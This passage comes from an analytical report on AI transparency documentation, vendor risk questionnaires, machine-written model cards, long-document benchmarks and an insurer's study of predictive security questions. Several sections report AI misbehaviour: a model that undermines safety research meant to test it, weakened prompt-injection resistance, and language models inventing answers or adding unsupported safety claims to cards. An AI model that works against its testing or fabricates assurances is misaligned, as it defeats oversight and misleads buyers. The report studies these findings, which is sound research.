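Adding up the percentages gives an average of 1.2 of these five sections per card overall and 2.4 for the most downloaded models. The popular models' cards had 2.7 times as many words and covered about twice as many subjects. Liang and colleagues identified the sections by searching for keywords, so a section could count as present even if it contained one vague sentence.

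Some of the extra words were boilerplate. Among cards with a limitations section, 12% had a disclaimer there, such as a warning that the model was "not intended for production". For the 100 most downloaded models, the figure was 89%. But the cards for those 100 models were also more likely to discuss actual weaknesses. About half of their limitations sections covered problems with the training data, compared with 30% overall, and the difference was similar for problems with the model itself.

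Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card affects how many people download a model. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with downloads of 92 similar models.

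The results differed between two batches of models. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, with no clear change in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. However, they uploaded the second batch only a week later, so the holiday fell in the three weeks after each upload. It should also have reduced downloads in the comparison group. With so few models in the second batch, a jump in the popularity of one or two could explain much of the 29% rise.

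Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a card informs people, because a frank section on limitations should discourage some of them from downloading the model. The trial compared almost no documentation with about 600 words, so it is weak evidence about the difference between 60 pages and 300.

### Ninety-seven names for one subject

Even when the documentation contains the information, it can be hard to find. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 Hugging Face cards and the documentation of five leading models. They counted 947 different section names, or about nine per model. Usage information appeared under 97 names, and evaluation information under 52.

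Long documents are harder to compare when developers use different headings and terms. A buyer can read a one-page card in full, but with several 200-page cards she depends on headings and text searches, and she may conclude that a developer left something out when it appears under another name.

Mamirov and colleagues then scored the public documentation of 50 models against a weighted list of subjects. Three language models classified each subject, by majority vote, as covered in detail, only mentioned or left out. The biggest gaps were in safety. Across all 50 models, the documentation lost 148 points on deceptive behaviour, 124 on hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and 116 on child safety.

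The weights partly explain this ranking. Each of these three subjects was worth four points per model and could lose up to 200 points in total, while a subject worth one point could lose only 50. Still, the documentation lost between 58% and 74% of the available points on each of the three subjects, which would be a large gap at any weight.

### Longer answers, lower scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators, with one point for each piece of information a company disclosed well enough. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024.

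Most of that fall comes from a change in which companies were covered, rather than from companies becoming more secretive. The newcomers included xAI, which scored only 14. Nine companies appeared in both years, and seven of them scored lower in 2025. Wan and colleagues report the change for eight of the nine, and the average drop was just under 6 points, about a third of the overall fall.

Even those 6 points are hard to interpret, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. Wan and colleagues also made some of the rest stricter. In 2024, a developer could earn a point for a description as broad as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for. To find out how much the new indicators matter, someone would have to score the 2024 disclosures against the 2025 list.

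Some of the decline is clearly real, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025.

The companies' answers got longer, partly because Wan and colleagues had asked for answers that readers could understand without consulting other documents. IBM, for example, included its risk-test scores in its answer. Wan and colleagues found that the longer answers addressed the indicators more directly.

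Other additions took up dozens of lines without telling the reader anything about the model. Anthropic repeated the same statement, that the information was proprietary, for 27 of the 100 indicators, and Google acknowledged that it didn't disclose the information for 30. These answers are slightly better than blanks because they show that the company considered the question.

The seven companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored about twice as high on average as the six whose public documents Wan and colleagues searched. One possible explanation is that a company can disclose facts that no outsider could find. Another is that companies that agree to take part may be more open to begin with. On the six indicators that required a company to make something public, such as the model's code, the companies that prepared reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. This gap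 is much smaller than the overall one, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

Wan and colleagues also sent each company its draft scores, and the clarifications and new disclosures that followed raised scores by almost 10 points on average. A buyer might likewise learn more by following up with a vendor about its weakest answers than by adding questions to the form.

### Page counts and scores

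The table lists the page counts given earlier beside five companies' scores in the index. The last column includes only the ten indicators about the model's risks and the measures to reduce them.

| Model | Pages in card | Index score, out of 100 | Risks and mitigations, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | No card | 14 | 0 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 14.5 | 31 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 17 | 41 | 3 |
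| o3 (OpenAI) | 31.5 | 35 | 7 |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 122 | 46 | 7 |

Wan and colleagues elsewhere give Meta's score as 28 and Anthropic's as 43, but this wouldn't change the order.

Among the five companies, those with longer cards generally disclosed more, but the benefit seems to level off. Anthropic's card was almost four times as long as OpenAI's, yet both companies got seven of the ten points on risks and mitigations. The extra 90 pages may still have been useful, because a subject earns one point whether the developer covers it in a paragraph or a chapter, and information from any public source counts, not just the card. Five companies are also too few to separate the effect of length from each company's general attitude to openness.

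How informative a company looks also depends on the checklist. xAI's documentation scored about 80% in the *AI Transparency Atlas*, compared with 14 out of 100 in the index. In the *Atlas*, Mamirov and colleagues looked at newer documents, including those for Grok 4.1, and gave almost half of the total weight to safety tests and critical risks. A third of the index covers the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, and xAI disclosed very little about those.

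### Test results that nobody can repeat

System cards contain many test results, and to check one, an outsider has to know how the developer ran the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard tests), and checked whether each result came with a minimum set of details for repeating it.

For ordinary tests, only two settings were required: the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. Tests in which a model carries out a task in many steps also required a plan and limits. At least one required detail was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The plan and limits were always missing for the multi-step tests.

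For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers gave none of the basic settings, while outsiders gave about 17% of them. For 98% of all pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually can't compare two sources. When several organisations had published the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

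These figures may make the original documents look worse than they are. Much of the database comes from leaderboards and shared files, so it could easily lack a setting that a developer printed in a PDF. This problem is more serious for another finding, that the typical benchmark had only three of its 28 documentation fields (10.7%) filled in. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a descriptive card in the database, so the typical benchmark was almost certain to score badly.

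If the settings are missing, a shorter card won't help. Developers could add both settings to each result in a single line, which would make the card slightly longer and much easier to check.

### The claims in one card

Khuu and colleagues traced the 74 claims they found in OpenAI's GPT-5 card to 22 safety and performance requirements that the claims seemed meant to satisfy. Of these claims, 29 supported a single requirement, that the model should have little or no ability to help with chemical or biological weapons. Fairness and support for multiple languages had one claim each. For fairness, OpenAI named a benchmark and gave the scores but didn't define fairness.

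A bank that wants to use GPT-5 to help with loan applications will care more about fairness than weapons, but the 60-page card has only one test relevant to that use. Writing more about weapons may still be right, since a biological attack could kill far more people than a biased answer.

Even the evidence on weapons varied in strength. OpenAI assessed the model's biological capabilities in several ways, but its case on chemical weapons relied on one threshold assessment and on the safeguards working. Khuu and colleagues also found that OpenAI didn't name the "12 independent PhD experts" involved in one set of tests or explain why it left out their names. Outsiders can't judge whether those experts had the right expertise.

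The card contained a plan for further research on emotional dependence on the chatbot, but no results. The question bank's item about whether managers intend to make a system interpretable has the same weakness. The lack of results matters here because the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, filed the same month, concerns the effect of ChatGPT's conversations on a vulnerable teenager.

The study also suggests how long a careful reading takes. Two people extracted the claims, then met with a third expert to agree on the list. The meetings alone took about ten hours over three weeks. At the same rate, a 319-page card would need more than 50 hours of meetings. A buyer doesn't have to catalogue every claim, but few could spend even a fraction of that time on each model they consider.

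### The argument over very long cards

flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Fable*, a critical blog post, calls the 319-page card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "bloated". Yet the same critic found it more consistent than the 244-page card for Mythos Preview, which had "many simple flaws". In this case, a hostile reader thought the longer card was the better one.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that Anthropic had disclosed important bad news, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute had shown that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. The model had also become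 worse at handling conversations about self-harm and at resisting prompt injection, where someone hides malicious instructions in the material that a model reads.

A reader who skims could easily miss them. Even someone who finds the sevenfold increase needs to know the starting rate, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% calls for a different response than a rise from 5% to 35%.

The best argument for long cards is that Simula could criticise these results only because Anthropic had published them. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, a separate document on the dangers of its models, is another example. Mowshowitz's review of it, *Anthropic Risk Report*, picks out a case in which Anthropic directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and another in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. These cases appeared in sections 5.2.4 and 5.2.5, and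 an editor who wanted a shorter report might well have cut them.

The most famous models attract expert readers within days, and these specialists can read the whole model card or system card and tell everyone else what matters. But perhaps only two people at the buyer's company will ever see a vendor's answers to a private questionnaire, so if they miss the important answer, nobody else will point it out.

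A developer can also include the detail without hiding the main argument. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings is more than 65 pages long, but about two pages near the start set out its core argument. The rest of the argument is organised under eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and a specialist who doubts this can turn straight to the nine pages of evidence.

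A clearly organised card can still contain results that outsiders can't check. Simula found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the June card, because they depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, very large amounts of computing power or settings unavailable to customers. Simula also criticised Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details about contamination, which occurs when test questions get into the training data and inflate the scores. It still judged that Anthropic disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did.

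### Reviews that drew on unpublished material

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports with access to non-public material, so it can check claims that readers of the public version can't.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the August report. They call their review "relatively lightweight", and they didn't have the level of access that Anthropic has since described for independent evaluators. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. They say Anthropic made no redactions and that they didn't change any conclusions during the publication process.

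A developer may have good reasons to leave evidence out of the public version of a report. For example, a detailed account of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. But readers can't allow for evidence they don't know about, and a few missing examples could affect their judgement more than the report's length does.

METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It used extensive non-public data to assess the risk from AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For a regulator, whether a model has crossed such a threshold may be the most important information in the document.

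In an earlier review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also looked beyond the published documents, using its own tests of the model and non-public evidence from Anthropic alongside the system card and outside research. A review can also improve the document. When METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report's section on automated research, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version broadly as METR's updated review described.

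### What readers want from these documents

Between February and April 2026, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people at nine organisations, including engineers, technical evaluators and policy staff. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted to know whether they could repeat a result, while all the policy staff wanted to know who had reported it. The policy staff also said people in policy have little time to work through technical details and need clear conclusions.

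Reuel and colleagues therefore built two views of the same full record. The research view gives specialists a list of each missing setting. The shorter summary view, for policy staff, replaces that list with a plain sentence, such as a warning that nobody has documented how the model was prompted during testing.

One policy interviewee said the time saved was "huge", but people tend to be polite about a tool when its makers are asking the questions. The interviews also can't measure how much of a card people read or what they remember. OpenAI could test this fairly easily, since it publishes some of its system cards as web pages. It could show the summary first to a random half of visitors and the full card to the rest, then ask both groups to name the model's most serious known weakness.

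## Tests of language models that write or read the documents

A company that uses a language model to answer questionnaires might avoid the fatigue that researchers saw in household surveys. Usually, software searches the company's policies, test reports and old questionnaires for relevant passages, a language model drafts an answer from them, and an employee approves or corrects the draft.

*Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) includes a typical drafting instruction for a system that answers questions about AI policy. The model must use only the passages it receives, cite them, and say when they are insufficient "without guessing". As the title suggests, improving the search doesn't always improve the answers, because the model can still misread a passage or guess despite the instruction.

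### Machine-written model cards

Model cards are a good test of automated answering because they have fixed headings and researchers can check the text against its sources. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tested two of Google's Gemini models using 48 detailed cards from Hugging Face. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking sorted the text of each card under standard headings, with instructions to add nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new version of each card from the files and research paper of the model it described, without seeing the original card.

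In the sorting task, Gemini kept 94% of the facts from the typical card but only 48% from the worst. It didn't lose significantly more facts from longer cards, though 48 cards are too few to rule out a modest effect. Gemini also added unsupported statements or misreadings to 147 of 1,440 sections (10%), most often under "intended users" and "ethical considerations". In one case, it added broad claims about safety practices that weren't in the original card, which would give false assurance on a risk questionnaire.

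Language models marked the 48 cards that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from scratch. They found no errors in 26 of them and between one and three incorrect sections in each of the other 22. One of the two main markers was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, and Toma and colleagues didn't check the verdicts by hand, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 2,541 sets of documents and ten models. Each model wrote a card from a research paper alone. The researchers compared each card with a reference card that other language models had compiled from the paper, the code and the Hugging Face page. They measured how many of the reference card's completed fields the model had also completed. Three more language models rated a sample of 500 cards from 1 to 5 on qualities such as faithfulness to the source.

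| Model writing the card | Fields completed (model cards) | Faithfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 79% | 4.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 3.97 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 22% | 4.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 4.08 |

Even the best model left out 21% of the fields. GPT-5 Mini left out far more, but what it wrote was rated highly. Qwen3-30B-A3B may have had an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues also used it to select the evidence for the reference cards. The ratings also can't show what share of statements were false.

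On average, the models completed fewer than half the fields on ethics. Also giving the best model the code and the Hugging Face page barely improved its cards, which suggests that it was failing to use information it already had.

### Blanks and invented answers

Automation didn't reduce the number of blanks overall in the Gemini test, where the model was instructed to write "Insufficient information" if the files didn't contain an answer. The published counts add up to 530 empty sections in the generated cards and 512 in the originals. Blanks about how developers had prepared the training data fell from 20 cards to 7, while blanks about the licence rose from 14 to 25. But if the form or the vendor requires an answer to everything, the model can't leave a gap where it has no evidence, and may fill it with fluent text that nobody has checked.

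Models also invent answers when the documents don't contain one. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 models that anyone can download. Some of the questions were about people, things or details that appeared nowhere in the documents. When given 32,000 tokens of documents, the typical model invented an answer to about a quarter of these questions, and the best model to about 1%.

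The models usually invented answers more often when the documents were longer. Only 11 of them were tested with 200,000 tokens, and all 11 invented answers more than 10% of the time. The rate rose from 7% to 70% for GLM 4.6 but only from 7% to 10% for Qwen3 Next, so a vendor's choice of model could matter more than the length of its files. Roig, who works for the company Kamiwaza AI, didn't test the leading closed models.

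### Many questions in one prompt

Language models can put less effort into each question when answering many at once. For *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) chose questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts when each was asked alone, then put several in one prompt. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when a prompt contained ten difficult science questions.

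The researchers could measure the reasoning of the open models in detail. For a prompt with k questions, the typical relationship was:

reasoning per question ÷ reasoning when asked alone ≈ k^(−0.54)

When a language model answered ten questions together, it used about 29% as much reasoning on each one as it would have used on that question alone. This did the most harm on questions that needed long reasoning and did not affect short factual questions.

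*Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) reports a more favourable result: putting several questions in one prompt cut the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 from 2,926 tokens per question to 731, with little effect on accuracy, apparently because models often overthink easy questions. This is compatible with the findings of Li and colleagues, who also found that random batches of six science questions, not limited to those the model reliably got right, lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 5 by only 0.9 points.

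A language model probably needs little reasoning to answer "Do you encrypt customer data?" To decide whether the safety tests covered every intended use, it has to compare several documents, and its answer could be worse if it is given 50 questions in one prompt. This effect resembles satisficing but is much easier to avoid. A vendor can send each difficult question in a separate prompt, so that the model handles late questions the same way as early ones.

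*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on repeated document edits. Each extra 1,000 tokens of document length reduced the model's ability to preserve the content by about 0.7% after two rounds of editing and 3.6% after 20. A vendor that uses a language model to revise the same long answer file for every new customer could gradually corrupt correct answers.

### The employee who approves the drafts

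If software drafts the answers, an extra question adds almost no work for the vendor until someone has to approve the answer. Vendors will have less reason to complain about long forms, and buyers will have less reason to shorten them. But if an employee spends two minutes on each draft, a 300-question form still takes ten hours to approve. At the 10% error rate from the card-sorting test, about 30 of the drafts would need correcting.

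No one seems to have published an experiment on how well employees catch these errors as the number of drafts grows. The closest evidence is probably the finding that food-safety inspectors cited fewer violations as their working day went on. Approving drafts may be harder in one respect, because an invented answer looks finished and hides the missing information that a blank would reveal.

Toma and colleagues suggest concentrating human checks on the sections where errors are most common. This would save time but miss most of the errors. The two worst sections contained only 30 of the 147 errors, and even the seven worst contained fewer than half.

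The employee also has more incentive to correct errors that make the vendor look worse. Suppose 15 of the 30 errors make the vendor look better and 15 make it look worse. If she catches 90% of the unflattering errors but only half of the flattering ones, about nine errors will remain, and seven or eight of them will be flattering. The buyer would get answers biased in the vendor's favor even though the software's errors were evenly split.

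### Searching hundreds of pages

Software can also reduce the work of reading long documents. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (Ak, Mohta and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three Qwen models on questions about long documents. When Claude received whole PDFs, accuracy was 43 points lower for documents of 125–150 pages than for those of 50–75 pages, mostly because the larger files exceeded a limit and the requests failed. When software first searched for the relevant pages, accuracy varied by at most 5 points across document lengths.

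The best system in that test, which let Claude search the text and open individual pages, tables and figures, scored only 66%. A buyer therefore can't assume an answer is right just because the document's length caused no problem.

The text around a fact can matter more than the length of the document. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested how well small models find facts in text. For one of them, adding 32,000 tokens of neutral text did not reduce accuracy, but adding a few sentences that contradicted the evidence eliminated most of it. A system card contains a lot of competing text, such as results for an older model or for the same model without its safeguards. Larger models may handle competing text better.

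The documents in *XL-DocBench* (2026) have a median length of 211 pages, about as long as the longest system cards. The best system, GPT-5.4 with a search tool, answered 44% of 1,519 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.6, given the extracted text without a search tool, got 40%. Models that read without searching did worse on longer documents. The researchers had removed the easier questions, so the models would fail less often in everyday use.

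Questions that required checking whether a list was complete were among the hardest, and no system got more than 31% of them right. A buyer's software may therefore find one reported incident but miss others.

Searching can also make a model less likely to say that the documents don't contain the answer. On questions that the documents couldn't answer, GPT-5.4 was right 71% of the time with the extracted text but only 22% with one of the search systems. *XL-DocBench* attributes this to partly relevant pages that lead the model to answer anyway. This is a serious weakness for risk reviews, where the most important finding may be that the vendor never ran a test.

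Difficulty matters as well as length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several leading models did well on some long-document tasks, but performance collapsed when the tasks were made harder. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In a slightly newer result from July 2026, reported in *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol met every marking criterion on 30.7% of tasks in a set limited to those that at least two leading models had failed. Common mistakes on that benchmark included ignoring footnotes and exclusions. None of these tests covered the GPT-6 family or Claude Fable 5.2, so today's best models may do considerably better.

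Software may be especially useful for finding contradictions. In the Gemini test, the markers flagged a card that gave a model's vocabulary as 250,880 tokens. The configuration file had the same figure, but the paper cited beside it gave 250,680. A similar check might have caught the wrong risk level in the summary of Anthropic's June card. A buyer could run such a check on 240 pages with little more effort than on 24, though she would still have to find out which figure was right.

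### Longer checklists for automatic graders

Buyers can also have a language model grade answers against a checklist, much as the *AI Transparency Atlas* did with documentation. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the checklist gets longer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded 160 machine-written answers and summaries, half of which people had judged faithful to their sources. A text passed only if it met every item on the checklist.

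| General checks | Faithful texts passed | Unfaithful texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 | 41.2% | 95.0% |

The seven extra checks caught few additional errors but made the grader reject many good texts. One check prohibited conclusions that the source did not directly support, although people had accepted reasonable inferences.

Longer checklists worked well when the extra checks were good. In a separate test on security reports, increasing the number of handwritten checks from two to six raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52% to 100%, while the share of correct reports that passed stayed at about 96%.

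Requiring an answer to pass every check magnifies small errors. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good answers, independently of the others, only about 60% of good answers (0.95^10) will pass all ten. When Asgari and colleagues put the same ten general checks in a paragraph and asked for an overall judgement, 75% of the faithful texts passed. A buyer who rejects vendors for a single "no" on a 300-item form has the same problem on a larger scale.

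Grading several things together can itself cause errors. In *BatchGEMBA* (2025), GPT-4o graded translations, and the correlation used to measure the quality of its grades fell from 0.61 to 0.34 when it graded two at a time instead of one. GPT-4o is an old model, and some versions did better with four translations than with two. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows earlier research in having language models judge each criterion separately. This is meant to keep the verdict on one criterion from influencing the next, but it won't fix a bad criterion.

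Language models can't yet reliably edit checklists either. When Asgari and colleagues had Claude models review a handwritten checklist for gaps and ambiguity, the models added requirements that weren't in the task, such as advice on fixing the problems. The share of correct reports that passed the checklist fell from 97% to 6%.

The models also deleted useful checks. Of 186 deleted checks, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, while only two had helped fail a correct report. The researchers could identify the useful checks because they knew which reports were flawed.

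## Choosing questions by how well their answers predict incidents

Cyber insurers and their brokers ask companies about their security before arranging cover, and later learn which companies had incidents. Most readers of risk questionnaires don't have both sets of records. For *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker, checked which of its clients' answers to a self-assessment with hundreds of questions went with fewer claims.

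### Matching answers to claims

The analysts looked at nine kinds of security control that they expected to affect how often attacks succeed. Most of the questions allowed only "yes" or "no". Where clients had picked from a list, the analysts set a minimum that counted as "yes", and they dropped questions with free-text answers. They compared the answers with claims from November 2020 to November 2021, including incidents that clients reported but that led to no insured loss. Over that period, 9.6% of companies had an incident.

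For each question, they calculated the *signal strength*:

signal strength = incident rate among companies answering "no" ÷ incident rate among companies answering "yes"

A signal strength of 1 means that the answer doesn't help predict incidents. The highest signal strength, 5.58, went to a question about whether the company uses software that enforces its security settings and reapplies them across its systems. A question about whether the company aims to patch high-severity software flaws within seven days scored 2.19.

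A question's usefulness depends on both its signal strength and how many companies give each answer. Marsh McLennan published the share answering "yes", so we can calculate each question's sensitivity and specificity, treating "no" as the warning. The last column of the table shows how often a random company that had an incident would give a worse answer than a random company that didn't, counting a tie as half.

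| Question | Signal strength | Answered "yes" | Sensitivity | Specificity | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforces configuration settings | 5.58 | 96% | 19% | 98% | 58% |
| Manages administrator rights on desktops | 2.92 | 35% | 84% | 37% | 61% |
| Has advanced security software on devices | 2.23 | 82% | 33% | 84% | 58% |
| Aims to patch high-severity flaws in seven days | 2.19 | 24% | 87% | 25% | 56% |
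| Aims to patch critical flaws in seven days | 1.57 | 53% | 58% | 54% | 56% |

### Two questions that do different jobs

Among 1,000 such companies, 96 would have an incident. Forty would answer "no" to the question about configuration settings, and 18 of those 40 would have an incident, a rate of 45%, so a "no" is a good reason to investigate. A "yes" is much less informative, because the 960 companies that answered "yes" would have the other 78 incidents, a rate of 8%, which is close to the average of 9.6%.

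For the question about patching high-severity flaws, by contrast, a "yes" is more informative than a "no". Of the 1,000 companies, 760 would answer "no", and their incident rate of 11% is barely above average. Only 12 of the 240 companies answering "yes" would have an incident, a rate of 5%. An insurer could reasonably offer those 240 a discount but would learn little by investigating the other 760.

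The question about administrator rights separates the two groups best, although its signal strength is only about half that of the configuration question. A buyer who ranked questions by signal strength alone would put them in the wrong order for separating the groups. Even the best question orders only 61% of pairs correctly, compared with 90% for the five good items in the earlier example, so a useful form needs several questions.

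If incidents were rarer, each question would still catch the same share of them. If only 2% of companies had an incident, the configuration question would catch 19% of incidents and clear 96% of safe companies, and the risk would be 1.7% after a "yes" and 9.4% after a "no". The patching question would catch 87% of incidents and clear 24% of safe companies, and the risk would be 1.05% after a "yes" and 2.3% after a "no". But about nine in ten "no" answers on configuration would be false alarms, compared with a little over half at the real incident rate.

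### Why multifactor login scored badly

Insurers commonly require multifactor authentication, but individual questions about it predicted incidents poorly. Requiring it for all remote logins had a signal strength of 1.25, compared with 0.85 for all administrator accounts and 0.84 for the most critical data. A signal strength of 0.85 means that companies answering "yes" had about 18% more incidents than those answering "no". Answering "yes" to all three questions had a higher combined signal strength of 1.44.

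Marsh McLennan concludes that multifactor login works only when a company uses it everywhere. That is plausible, because an attacker can bypass a protected administrator account through an unprotected remote login. But Marsh McLennan also treats the scores below 1 as showing no discernible effect. If a score of 0.85 can be noise, so can a score of about 1.18, which is proportionally as far above 1.

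Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, compare this result with studies of individual accounts, where multifactor login looks far more effective. A study of Microsoft accounts found that it reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may apply multifactor login inconsistently, or that Marsh McLennan's clients are larger and attract more skilled attackers. Either way, a control can be worth having even if asking about it does little to predict which companies will have incidents.

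### How a good question wears out

When Marsh McLennan repeated the analysis in 2025, more companies reported having the security controls it covered. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), the share with a target for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%, and the share with security software that monitors devices for attacks rose from 82% to 91%. Multifactor login became nearly universal.

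A question that almost everyone answers "yes" to predicts few incidents. If the signal strength of the critical-flaws question had stayed at 1.57, the rise in "yes" answers to 89% would have cut its sensitivity from 58% to 16%. The signal strength could easily have fallen too. The question is about a *target*, so a company can change its answer by editing a policy document. If the companies that switched to "yes" were otherwise typical of those that had said "no", and none patched any faster, the signal strength would have dropped to about 1.28.

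In 2025, the more useful questions were about how fully and how well a company had deployed a control. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each 25% increase in the share of workstations and laptops with monitoring software was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. Phishing-resistant multifactor login was associated with a 9% lower likelihood than other kinds. Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a serious incident.

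Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) gives similar examples. Realistic, up-to-date training was a stronger predictor of better results than the number of training sessions, and automated patching was a stronger predictor than relying on standard severity scores alone.

These newer questions are weak predictors by themselves. Reductions of 13% and 9% correspond to signal strengths of only about 1.15 and 1.10, though the 2023 and 2025 studies may have counted incidents differently. Questions about coverage also take more work to answer, since a manager may know that the company has monitoring software but not how many laptops run it.

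If companies really did start patching faster, asking about it may have helped make them safer, even as the answers became less useful for telling them apart. The owner of a form can keep such a question as a reminder, but shouldn't count the answers as evidence that one vendor is safer than another. Insurance Portal's *Cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks* notes that Marsh McLennan updates its questions as threats change. An AI questionnaire would probably need updating too, because vendors will learn which answers buyers reward.

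### How far to trust the ranking

Nobody seems to have checked the companies' answers. If some poorly protected companies falsely answered "yes", they would have raised the incident rate in the "yes" group and made good questions look less predictive. This matters less for a buyer whose vendors' answers also go unchecked, because she needs to know how well the answers predict incidents, whether or not they are true. But the ranking could be wrong for her vendors if they have a stronger reason to lie than Marsh McLennan's clients did.

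The controls also tend to occur together, but Marsh McLennan tested each one separately and warns against adding or multiplying the scores. Multiplying the top ten would imply that a company answering "no" to all of them was almost 2,000 times as likely to have an incident as one answering "yes" to all. Many of the questions probably identify the same well-funded security departments, so the tenth "yes" adds much less information than the first.

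Some of the signal may also come from the type of organisation. Education had an incident rate of 18.8%, compared with 7.0% in manufacturing. Only 16% of educational organisations managed administrator rights in the way the question describes, compared with 35% of all companies, so a "no" partly indicates that the organisation is a school or university. But this can't fully explain the result for configuration settings, because companies that answered "no" to the configuration question had an incident rate of about 45%, far above the rate for education.

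Whether a control prevents incidents or is just common among careful companies matters little when a buyer is choosing between vendors, but a great deal when the buyer demands that a vendor adopt it. Woods and Seymour describe a study in which 69% of ransomware victims with multifactor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multifactor login has no obvious effect on whether a company can recover its files, so it was probably a sign of better security in general. A vendor that added it just to satisfy a buyer wouldn't gain the other security practices that usually accompany it.

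The report gives neither the number of companies nor any margins of error. If there were 1,000 companies, the incident rate among the 40 answering "no" on configuration could plausibly be from 30% to 60%, giving a signal strength between about 4 and 7.5. The question would still rank first on the list by this measure, but with a few hundred companies its rank would also be uncertain.

When analysts test many questions and publish the best, some will make the list by luck. If they tested 100 useless questions on 1,000 companies, and each question split the companies in half, the luckiest question would typically have a signal strength of about 1.6. That is about as high as the last three questions in Marsh McLennan's top ten (1.56 to 1.57). Luck is a much less likely explanation for the configuration question's result. With 1,000 companies, we would expect about four incidents by chance among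 the 40 that answered "no", not 18.

The usual safeguard is to choose questions using one set of companies and test them on another. The 2025 study is a partial test of this kind, because it used newer data. Hardening (the category that includes configuration settings), device monitoring and network monitoring all ranked near the top again. But managing administrator rights, which ranked second in 2023, was no longer in the top five. Its high rank in the first study could have been luck, or attackers could have changed how they work.

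Even the official ranking differs between versions of the 2025 announcement. The one on Marsh McLennan's website puts response planning fifth, behind hardening and three others, while the newswire version puts it fourth and leaves hardening out. The 2023 study had tested nine categories, all of them controls expected to affect how often attacks succeed. That choice was reasonable, but it excluded response planning, which later ranked among the best categories.

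The claims also came from an unusual year, during a surge in ransomware. All the clients were in the United States and Canada, according to Computer Weekly's *Prioritise automated hardening over traditional cyber controls, says report*. Marsh McLennan earns money from arranging insurance and advising on risk, and it planned to use the results in a commercial model of cyber losses. It therefore has an interest in showing that its questionnaire works, but no obvious interest in ranking configuration settings above multifactor login.

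### What other security studies found

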